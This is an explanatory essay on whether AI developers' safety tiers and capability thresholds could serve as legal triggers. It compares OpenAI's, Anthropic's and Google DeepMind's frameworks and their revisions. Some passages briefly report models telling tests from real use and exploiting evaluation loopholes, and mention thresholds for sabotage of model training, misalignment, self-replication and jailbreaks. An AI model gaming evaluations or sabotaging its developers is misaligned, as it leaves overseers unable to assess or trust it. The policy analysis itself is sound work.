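# AI Developers' Safety Tiers as Legal Thresholds

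## What safety tiers and legal thresholds are

In September 2026, OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra and rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level on its own scale. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) defines a model at this level as one that can, given the right tools, find previously unknown security flaws and use them to break into many well-defended systems without a person directing each step. No law attaches a consequence to this rating.

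"Critical" is a safety tier, meaning a named level on a ranked scale, with certain measures attached to it. Several large AI developers have such scales, and each publishes a developer framework that sets out its tiers, tests and protective measures. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Publishing and updating these frameworks is mostly voluntary.

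A law that puts special duties on the most dangerous AI models has to distinguish them from the rest, and the fact it uses to do so is the legal trigger. AI companies have already published their own dividing lines in some detail, so it is tempting for lawmakers to use those.

### The four parts of a threshold

Any threshold has four parts: a quantity, a cut-off, a judge, and a consequence. On a road with a limit of 65 miles per hour, the quantity is the car's speed and the cut-off is 65. The judge is a police officer with a radar gun, backed by a court, and the consequence is a fine. Changing any of the four parts changes who is fined, though people tend to think of the limit as just the number. If the police buy radar guns that read three miles per hour too low, a driver doing 67 isn't fined, even though the law is the same.

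Some thresholds concern a model's ability to help somebody make a biological weapon. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, through which AI developers coordinate on safety, uses the example of a system that can give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. The quantity here is the amount of help, which has no unit. The cut-off is defined in words and is less precise than it looks, because instructions that are clear to a virologist may be useless to a novice. The developer normally judges whether a model has reached it. The consequence is usually more protection. As its models approached the "High" threshold for biology in June 2025, OpenAI began strengthening safeguards, expanding testing, working with outside experts and adding security controls.

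The cut-off can also work differently in practice from what its wording suggests. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. A police officer needs a reading above 65 to write a speeding ticket, but these companies acted because they could not show that their models were below the cut-off. A model reaches that point well before tests show that it is above the cut-off.

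A determination is the decision that a model has or has not reached a tier, and someone other than the developer can make it. Lawfare explained that, under an executive order President Trump issued in June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The director uses a classified testing process, and developers join the scheme voluntarily. According to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (2026), the White House intends to keep the scheme's framework secret. Outsiders therefore cannot see where the cut-off lies.

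The equivalent of the radar gun is an evaluation, which is a test or set of tests of whether a model has a given capability. Developers may need a different one for each line. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a later pair of models, has one group of evaluations for High biological capability and another for Critical.

The result of an evaluation depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out a model's best performance. They can give the model better prompts, software tools, more computing time, or fine-tuning (further training on the task in question). A model that fails a task when simply asked may well succeed with the right tools and an hour to work. Testers must also choose which version to test. OpenAI's published cybersecurity results for Astra come from a configuration with special access for security work, while ordinary users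 get a more restricted one. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed.

Developers commonly combine the parts into an if-then commitment of the form "if a model can do X, then the company will take measures Y before it goes further." The "if" clause contains the quantity and the cut-off, and the "then" clause contains the consequence. Developers often don't state who judges whether a model has reached the cut-off. The reasons for committing early are partly practical. The Frontier Model Forum notes that protection against biological or cyber risks may take a lot of money and lead time, and that decisions become more ad hoc without thresholds set beforehand.

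### Four things that share the name

People use "tier" (or "level") for at least four different things, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

The first is capability. A capability threshold describes an ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. This is the most common type in developer frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum regards it as a compromise that is closer to actual danger than a measure of computing power and easier to measure than risk.

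Risk is likelihood times severity. Suppose a model could help someone carry out an attack that would kill 10,000 people, and that without safeguards the chance of this happening in a given year is 1 in 1,000. The expected toll is 10 deaths a year. If filters and identity checks reduce the chance to 1 in 100,000, the expected toll falls to 0.1, even though the underlying model's capabilities haven't changed. Aviation regulators use risk thresholds, such as a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They have long records of flights and a good understanding of how aircraft fail. AI developers have neither, so the probabilities in a calculation like this are currently mostly guesswork.

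Safety tiers can also be levels of safeguards, the measures that reduce the risk from a capable model. Safeguards include filters against misuse, limits on access, and protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, so anyone who copies them has the model). An older scale of this kind is the biosafety level, which specifies the containment a laboratory needs for a given microbe, down to where to put the sinks for washing hands. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) notes that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, modeled its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels.

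The last kind is a level of legal duty, which is what the law requires of a developer because its model falls in a certain class. This level may not match the other three.

Astra shows how widely a model's levels of capability, safeguards, risk and legal duty can differ. Its cybersecurity capability is at the top of OpenAI's scale, but its safeguards are also strong. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in tests of attempts to trick the model into forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Because of such safeguards, OpenAI judged the remaining risk low enough for release, though it did not express that judgment as a probability. The capability rating itself creates no legal duty, because no legal scale uses the term, although OpenAI has legal duties for other reasons.

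Legislators have mostly avoided these scales and counted computation instead. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets a threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training. Schuett and colleagues point out that computation is only a proxy for capability, and capability is only a proxy for risk. An efficiently trained small model may be dangerous, and a huge one may be harmless. But a developer can estimate the computation before training starts, whereas capabilities can emerge unpredictably during training, so a duty that applies before training can't easily depend on them.

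### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards according to how precise a legal line is. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) describes a rule as attaching a definite result to specified facts, as a 65-mile-per-hour speed limit does. A standard leaves a judgement to be made later, as when the law tells people to drive "no faster than is reasonable" or to take reasonable care. A court applying the speed limit needs only the driver's speed, while a court applying the standard has to look into the driving conditions and decide what would have been reasonable in them.

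Rules and standards differ largely in timing. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, describes rules as law that gets its content before people act, and standards as law that gets it afterwards. Rules therefore take more effort to write, because somebody has to think through the cases in advance. Standards take more effort to follow and apply, because everyone has to work out what they mean each time.

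Korobkin argues that rules work better where the same dispute recurs often, because the effort of writing the rule is spread over many cases, and that standards work better where the right answer changes quickly. His example is a safety device that is too expensive to be worth fitting one year and cheap enough the next. A rule excusing manufacturers from fitting it would be wrong by the second year, but a duty to take all cost-justified precautions would still be right. Frontier models are few and change fast, so standards seem to suit them better on both counts.

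Schuett and colleagues, however, list several advantages of rules: developers know what is required of them, and regulators can check compliance more easily and cheaply. A standard such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" leaves much of the interpretation to the companies, which know the most about the technology but also have the most to gain from a lenient reading. But companies can also follow the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. The same chapter cites the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars ran cleanly when their software detected an emissions test and much less cleanly on the road.

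In practice, the distinction between rules and standards is not sharp. If judges keep excusing drivers who had a good reason to speed, the speed limit becomes more like a standard. A law requiring landlords to provide "habitable" apartments is a standard, but Korobkin observes that it contains a rule once courts treat any apartment without heating as uninhabitable.

Developers' tiers fall between rules and standards. Like a rule, a tier has a named line and a consequence for crossing it, but the wording of the line can be vague. For example, one of the two ways for a model to count as Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws, without human intervention, in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Reasonable people could disagree about how many systems are "many" and what counts as "hardened". Evaluations remove some of the vagueness by turning the words into tasks and scores, but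 the company still interprets the standard it wrote. It chooses the evaluations, and OpenAI's determination on Astra rested on expert assessment as well as automated tests.

### What "fixed" can mean

To fix a threshold in law could mean fixing any of four things, and they behave quite differently over time.

A legal threshold could be a fixed number, such as 65 miles per hour or 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A fixed number doesn't adjust when circumstances change. As developers learn to get more capability out of each operation, models below a compute threshold become as capable as models above it used to be.

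It could mean fixed wording. A phrase like "reasonable speed" can stay in a statute for a century while its application changes with roads and cars. What counts as a "hardened" system will change in the same way because defenders keep improving their systems, so a model that met the description in 2026 might fail it in 2028 without having changed.

A fixed test is the most concrete of the four, and it makes results comparable from year to year. But tests become less useful over time. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, so the benchmark can't distinguish it from a stronger successor. OpenAI was also concerned about contamination, meaning that test material may have been included in the model's training data. It built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. If a statute had named the original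 benchmark, regulators would have had to keep using it until legislators amended the statute.

Finally, the law could fix a procedure for changing any of these: who may propose a change, whom they must consult, how much notice they must give, and whether anyone can appeal. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study requested by the state's governor, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". It recommends that policymakers have mechanisms for updating the values and, if necessary, replacing the metric, which amounts to fixing the procedure and letting the rest change.

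It matters which of these a law fixes, because a company can move the threshold by changing the parts left open. If it keeps its definition of Critical but switches to a test that models pass less often, it has moved the threshold, just as police with faulty radar guns change the speed limit they enforce.

California has given companies' safety tiers some legal force. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect at the start of 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an arrangement in which companies design their own risk practices and government bodies have the power to verify what the companies claim about them. Companies still choose what to promise. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains the "Critical" tier, but the company wrote a separate document for SB 53,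 with risk tiers numbered one to three. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported a complaint from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published the numbered tiers for any major model released since it adopted that document. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

So even where the law applies to a company's tiers, it applies to the ones the company put forward, as the company wrote them. Can a tier that a developer wrote for its own use serve as a legal threshold that determines whether the developer is fined or a release is halted? If so, what happens to the legal duty when the developer revises the tier?

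## How AI developers define their tiers

If a law used a developer's tier to decide whether to fine somebody, people outside the company would need to be able to tell from the tier's wording when a model had reached it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind worry about much the same dangers, but they word their thresholds quite differently. Anthropic, whose AI Safety Levels are probably the best-known scale, no longer uses levels to plan for future models.

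### From biosafety levels to AI Safety Levels

Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on biosafety levels, which run from 1 to 4. At level 1, students can grow a harmless strain of *E. coli* on an open bench. Tuberculosis bacteria spread through the air, so growing them requires level 3, where fans draw air into the lab and staff open samples only inside ventilated cabinets. At level 4, for viruses such as Ebola, staff typically wear sealed suits with their own air supply.

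Biologists rank microbes by risk group, a separate scale from biosafety levels, which describe lab precautions. HIV belongs to risk group 3, but hospital labs routinely test blood that may contain it at biosafety level 2 because the virus doesn't spread through the air. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, used "ASL" for both models and safeguards. A 2024 revision restricted the term to safeguards, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined its ASL Standards as sets of technical and operational measures.

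The analogy to biosafety levels fails because biologists know more about their microbes than AI developers know about their models. Doctors had studied tuberculosis for generations before anyone assigned it a biosafety level, so they knew how it spread and how often it killed. An AI developer has to plan safeguards before training a model, which means forecasting what the model will be able to do. Even after training, the developer can miss abilities that users later bring out with better tools or prompts.

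Biosafety levels and AI safety tiers also differ in who assigns them. Public health agencies publish recommended biosafety levels for common microbes, so American labs all handle tuberculosis bacteria in much the same way. Each AI developer grades its own models on its own scale.

Anthropic itself had difficulty specifying safety levels in advance. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, 2026, uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs) only to describe the protections on existing models. For future capabilities, the company found that listing specific controls in advance was "overly rigid". It had already dropped a commitment to define each level's tests before reaching the level below, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". The current policy contains no definition of "ASL-4" for a legislator to adopt in a statute.

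### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic now has four capability thresholds. Two cover help with chemical and biological weapons, one for known kinds and the other for new kinds. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly commit sabotage, for instance by manipulating how a company trains its next model. The fourth covers systems that can automate the work of large research teams or speed it up dramatically. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks.

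For each threshold, Anthropic describes the safeguards it plans to use itself and those it recommends for the whole industry. For known weapons, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which include classifiers (programs that screen conversations for dangerous content), checks on users exempted from the classifiers, and rewards for people who report ways around them. For new weapons, it plans to extend those protections to more kinds of use. It recommends that the industry go much further, with security strong enough that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to steal the model or reliably trick it into helping them.

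Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their influence. This makes a law that borrows the threshold ambiguous, because "the safeguards that Anthropic attaches to novel weapons capability" could mean the ones it plans to apply or the stricter ones it thinks every developer should apply.

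Anthropic publishes its determinations in Risk Reports every three to six months. Its experts draft each report, colleagues criticize it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance, normally hear about the decision afterwards. Anthropic needs their approval only if its case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

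Anthropic must arrange an outside review if the Trust requests one, or if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out so much that an outside researcher couldn't judge its conclusions.

### OpenAI's High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has been at version 2 since April 2025. In August 2026, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI would change the framework to suit more capable models. OpenAI's November 17 system card still used the High and Critical levels.

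OpenAI's framework covers three domains: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI adds a domain only if a severe harm is plausible and the relevant capability is measurable. The harm must also be one that people couldn't have caused with older tools, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe harm" means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. These figures are rough, but a court could apply them more easily than the word "severe" alone.

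OpenAI rates a model High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it opens an unprecedented kind of route to such harm. High models need security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release. For cybersecurity only, High models also need protection against their own misbehavior before large-scale use inside OpenAI. Critical models need safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI intends to release them. OpenAI doesn't list those safeguards in the framework, but commits to halting further development until it has specified them.

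To decide whether a model has reached a given level, OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached it. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders. The group can order deeper work, such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts, before it decides whether the model has reached the level and recommends what to do. A score above the preset mark isn't decisive, because the group weighs all the evidence, including how good the tests were.

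OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms.

### Google DeepMind's capability levels

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) covers four domains. The first is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the second is cyberattacks. The third is harmful manipulation, where a model changes people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings. Google DeepMind labels its manipulation threshold exploratory, and OpenAI deals with persuasion outside its framework. The fourth combines automated AI research with misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions.

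The main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April the company added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is "significant but not severe". So far the tracked levels exist only for weapons and misalignment. The company also sets alert thresholds a little below the critical levels, so that a model doesn't cross a critical level unnoticed between rounds of testing.

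Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model that reaches a Critical Capability Level needs a safety case, which is a structured argument that its risks are acceptable. The company also recommends a security level for the model's weights. For biological and cyber capabilities, this is the second level on a scale from RAND, an American research institute, plus extra measures against insiders and well-funded criminals. But the company can use weaker security than it recommends if that security matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

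OpenAI has a similar exception with more conditions. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, as long as this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must publicly admit the change and remain more protective than the competitor. In both frameworks, a tier's requirements can therefore depend on how other companies behave. That may be sensible for a company that can't control its rivals, but a law could achieve the same thing more directly by binding the rivals too.

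Google DeepMind leaves the determination to "the appropriate governance function", which it doesn't name. It describes its governance structure in one short paragraph about legal, compliance and safety reviews. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis of the update, welcomes the new tracked levels and the stronger security but calls the governance section thin and criticizes the reliance on internal judgment.

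### The biological and cyber thresholds side by side

The table groups the thresholds by the kind of help a model gives. The companies' rankings don't correspond exactly, so thresholds in the same row cover similar subjects but may not be equally strict.

| Kind of help | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology: helping people with limited skills or resources | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | **High:** gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known threats | **Tracked level:** gives people with low to medium resources help that creates a material risk of significant harm. **Critical level:** gives the same people help that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
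| Biology: new weapons, or work without people | Substitutes for scarce, world-leading experts in developing new weapons | **Critical:** enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a regulated or new one without human intervention | No separate threshold |
| Cyber: more or larger attacks | No threshold | **High:** removes bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | **Critical level:** helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
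| Cyber: new attacks without human direction | No threshold | **Critical:** finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | No separate threshold |

The gaps in the table would matter a lot if a law held each developer only to its own tiers. If all three companies trained identical models with excellent hacking skills, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could owe duties because of those skills, while Anthropic would owe none. Anthropic might still protect its model well, but it would be doing so voluntarily.

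The companies also use different baselines to measure how much a model helps. For biological threats, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. For its threshold on new weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world whose best AI models are those of 2023. It states no baseline for its threshold on known weapons.

An old baseline helps catch gradual increases in danger. If developers only had to compare each model with last year's, their models could go from harmless to very dangerous in a series of small steps, none of them significant. But the comparison gets harder to run as the baseline ages, because testers in 2026 can deny a control group access to AI but can't easily give it the internet of 2021.

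### A worked example

A model might be very good at helping biology graduates grow a known pathogen, explaining each step and working out why an experiment failed. But if it can't do the work of the world's leading weapons specialists, a team that wanted to design a new pathogen would still have to recruit such a specialist.

Under Anthropic's policy, this model probably reaches the threshold for known weapons. The policy gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic technical background, and the graduates have one. The model might fall short if it helps them grow a pathogen but not spread it, because the threshold covers people who "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon. It might also fall short if the pathogen lacks serious potential for catastrophic damage, which the threshold also requires. The model doesn't reach the threshold for new weapons, because that depends on replacing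 the specialist.

OpenAI's High level is easier to reach in one respect because it covers creating a biological threat, with no mention of deploying it, so help with growing the pathogen could be enough. It is harder to reach in another because the help has to *enable* novices to create the threat. A model that raises a graduate's chance of success from 5% to 15% has clearly helped, but most graduates would still fail, so whether it has enabled them is open to interpretation.

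The model could count as Critical even though it can't replace a leading specialist. A model is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a dangerous new threat, and an assistant can do that without being able to take the expert's place. A model is also Critical if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can make a regulated pathogen with no human involved. Regulated pathogens include well-known ones, so a model could meet this condition by reliably following established methods.

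Google DeepMind's levels depend on people's resources, including but not limited to education. A graduate working alone is presumably a "low to medium resourced" actor. The company then asks what the model adds in "reference scenarios", which its framework doesn't describe, and whether this leads to additional expected harm at severe scale.

A model's tier can depend on how that phrase is read. Suppose two such graduates attempt an attack, the model raises each one's chance of success from 1% to 3%, and a successful attack would kill 10,000 people. The expected number of additional deaths is 2 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 400. If the phrase means that this expected increase must be severe, and severe means thousands of deaths, as it does at OpenAI, then 400 is too few and the model might reach only the tracked level. But the phrase could also mean any increase in the chance of a severe attack. An attack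 that kills 10,000 people is surely severe, so on that reading the model reaches the critical level. The framework's glossary defines neither "severe" nor "significant" harm.

So the model probably meets Anthropic's threshold for known weapons and OpenAI's High threshold, and it reaches one of Google DeepMind's two levels if the unpublished scenarios resemble the example. The companies would likely agree that the model needs protection but could disagree about how much, and a lawyer for any of them could reasonably argue that it hadn't met that company's threshold.

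### Reading the wording as a statute

Companies can use loose wording in their tiers because they interpret it themselves and can revise it. A statute needs more precise wording because it has to work even when the parties disagree about what it means and one of them has lawyers looking for gaps.

The best evidence that a model can "significantly help" a novice make a weapon would probably be an experiment in which researchers randomly assign novices to work with or without the model, then compare how many complete a laboratory task. Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so the task would involve a harmless organism that demands similar skills. Experts would then have to debate how similar the task is to making a weapon.

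Suppose 4 of 40 people succeed without the model and 8 of 40 succeed with it. Chance alone could easily produce a gap that size in such small groups, so the experiment hasn't shown that the model helps, even though the success rate doubled. On this data, a regulator that had to prove the model crossed the threshold would lose, and so would a developer that had to prove it didn't. Who bears the burden of proof could therefore matter more than which adverb the threshold uses.

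Developers have sometimes taken the burden of proof on themselves. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card says the company chose to treat that product as High in biology without definitive evidence. This is reasonable under a voluntary policy, where the company that chooses excessive caution bears the consequences, but a company facing penalties would have reason to insist on the evidence.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", but the framework doesn't say whether a "system" is a product or an installation, so people could disagree about what to count. When OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, the expert-led tests it described involved a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. A company that wanted to avoid the label could argue that two products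 aren't "many", and that a browser isn't a critical system like a power station's controls. A regulator could reply that the same browser may run on millions of computers, including ones in power stations, so a single flaw exposes many systems.

A legislature could fix much of this with definitions. It could list products by name and specify how many of them a model must break into when the products have the latest security updates and the model gets no human help after the first instruction. But it would have to keep the list current, and developers would know which products the regulator would test.

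Precise wording doesn't always solve the problem either. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the most mathematical in its policy. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold also applies if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and the speedup looks likely to lead to still faster progress.

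The policy defines a doubling in the speed of progress with an example. If computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, that year's progress is 9-fold (3 × 3). Doubling the speed means fitting two such years into one, which gives 81-fold progress (9 × 9).

Even so, Anthropic had to revise the threshold in July 2026 to address a case in which AI tools would speed up research enormously but other sources of progress would run out at the same time, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, which is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. It concedes in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic could rewrite its rule when it noticed the gap, without waiting for a legislature.

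OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement also includes a numerical criterion. A model can meet this level by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. This is measurable, but OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator. A legal duty that depended on it would take effect only after months of the acceleration it was meant to control. OpenAI's alternative is a leading indicator, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which could apply earlier but is vaguer.

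The consequences are as loosely worded as the triggers. OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a High model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, objects that the company specifies no level of assurance and concludes that the framework isn't much of a commitment. This seems right for legal use, because two engineers could agree on every fact about a model's safeguards and still disagree about whether they were sufficient. A regulator could ask the company to explain its reasoning, but would struggle to show that it had broken the rule.

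Anthropic acknowledges a similar weakness in its own approach, which relies on developers making a "strong argument" for safety. Developers may have very different ideas of what counts as a strong argument. Anthropic would prefer that third parties decide which developers must make such arguments and which arguments are good enough. At present, Anthropic's own executives judge its arguments.

### Other developers

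METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of twelve developers, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, looked for components the policies share and did not grade the policies. The shared components include capability thresholds that require new safeguards. METR used older texts for two of the three companies above, including the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which still had ASL Standards for future models.

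Twelve companies have adopted the same basic structure, so a law could plausibly require it. But their thresholds are not interchangeable, as the differences among just three of the companies show.

Magic, a small company that builds AI for programming, is unusual among the companies on METR's list. Its policy required full testing for dangerous capabilities once its models reached a set score on a public programming benchmark. A regulator could check such a score quickly, which makes the threshold easy to enforce. But it is easy to enforce mainly because it measures skill at programming puzzles, which is only loosely related to the ability to help somebody make a weapon.

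## How the tiers have been rewritten and applied since 2023

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024, and OpenAI has published two since December 2023. These counts are a poor measure of the tiers' stability, because a revision may change anything from a footnote to the whole scheme.

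A company can revise a tier by redefining the threshold, requiring different proof that a model is below it, or changing the safeguards that a model above it needs. Any of these changes would alter the duties under a law that adopted the tier, even if the tier kept its name.

### Changes to Anthropic's thresholds

Under its first policy, Anthropic treated autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers and keep running without human help, as a reason to strengthen its safeguards. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint". When a model reaches it, Anthropic does more testing and speeds up its work on stronger safeguards, but doesn't have to apply them yet. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company explains that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats,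 and later decided that the ability, at the level it had first considered, didn't call for ASL-3. The October 2024 revision also added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI research.

In March 2025 Anthropic split the research threshold in two. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, when it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one, AI R&D-5, when it could dramatically speed up the scaling of AI. The company also added a weapons threshold for models that substantially help moderately resourced state programs.

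Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this whole set in February 2026. Its weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons, whereas those in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. The threshold for known weapons now also requires that they have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Both changes narrow the threshold, though perhaps not by much in practice, since Anthropic's safeguards against misuse had mainly concerned chemical and biological weapons.

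In May 2026, Anthropic changed the threshold for new weapons again, making the condition about help harder to meet and the condition about damage easier, so it is hard to say whether the threshold rose or fell overall. Under the February wording, a model met it by significantly helping a group such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, if the resulting weapon could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Since May, the model has to substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists (Anthropic suggests hundreds), but the damage only has to be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model that makes an expert team much faster without replacing its chief designer might have met the February wording but would not meet the current one. A model that replaces the designer of a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 would meet only the current wording. Anthropic said it made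 the change to "better track the threat model of concern".

Anthropic has revised the threshold for automated research twice. In February a model met the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the overall pace of progress or doubling the productivity of researchers. If AI tools doubled what each researcher got done, but progress rose by only 30% because the company was short of computing power, the model would cross the threshold on the productivity reading and be far below it on the other. In April Anthropic chose the overall pace. In July it settled the further case, described earlier, in which AI speeds up research while other sources of progress run out.

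Anthropic (2026) writes in its log of policy updates that the April revision didn't significantly change the substance of the policy, but in its changelog it acknowledges "some substantive changes" to match the company's intent. Both descriptions may be sincere, since the company knew what it had meant. A court applying the February text wouldn't have known, and would have had to choose between two readings that gave opposite results. The revisions didn't all narrow the threshold. Unlike the February text, the July text also allows the threshold to be met by replacing the company's research staff at a competitive cost.

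### Changes to the proof Anthropic requires

Anthropic's first policy relied on tests it specified in advance. In October 2024 the company replaced them with an affirmative case, an evidence-based argument that a model is far enough below each threshold. Anthropic reasoned that preset tests could miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early. It also found that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

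The change made the policy stricter by putting the burden of proof on Anthropic, so a lack of evidence no longer counted in the model's favor. It also made the policy looser, because outsiders lost a fixed test that they could have held the company to.

The same revision removed several numerical commitments. Anthropic had promised to use 1% of computing power for elicitation, and to leave a sixfold margin, so that its tests would give warning while models were still well short of a dangerous level. It replaced these with a general duty to match a likely attacker's effort and with informal estimates of how quickly models would improve. It also extended one of the intervals between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led its teams to test frequently at the expense of quality.

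Anthropic had missed some of these requirements. It admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and hadn't designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin. It had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests without updating the policy, which was arguably a breach. Some tests also left out basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

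The company judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance. That is reasonable for a company learning how to test its models. But if the three-month interval had been a legal duty, the late tests would have been a violation, and the company could not have extended the deadline itself.

### Changes to the safeguards

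The October 2024 revision also made ASL-3 less specific by describing the protection Anthropic had to achieve instead of listing technical measures. It loosened the lower standard, ASL-2, by dropping a commitment to guard against distillation, in which an outsider uses a model's answers to train a copy of it. Anthropic said models at that level weren't yet dangerous enough to need this safeguard.

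On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of thieves that its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a very capable foreign intelligence service. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote.

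Anthropic argued that the danger from weapons arises when many people have an unguarded model. It said they are more likely to get one by finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards across many questions, than by stealing the weights, which few employees could do anyway. This seems plausible if a thief keeps the model, but less so if the thief posts the weights online, because many people would then have an unguarded model. For automated research, Anthropic argued that the main danger was a model sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't require theft.

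### Why Anthropic wrote version 3.0

In version 2.2, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 ended that unconditional commitment, separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and stopped listing fixed controls for future levels.

In announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) reviewed the old policy's achievements. It said the policy had pushed the company to build better filters against weapons-related requests, that ASL-3 had proved affordable, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks.

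But Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, and this mostly didn't happen. Anthropic found the thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" and often couldn't say whether a model had crossed one. Governments had turned toward competitiveness and growth. The higher levels might also require more than one company can do. Anthropic cited RAND's judgment that security against top-priority operations by the most capable states is "currently not possible".

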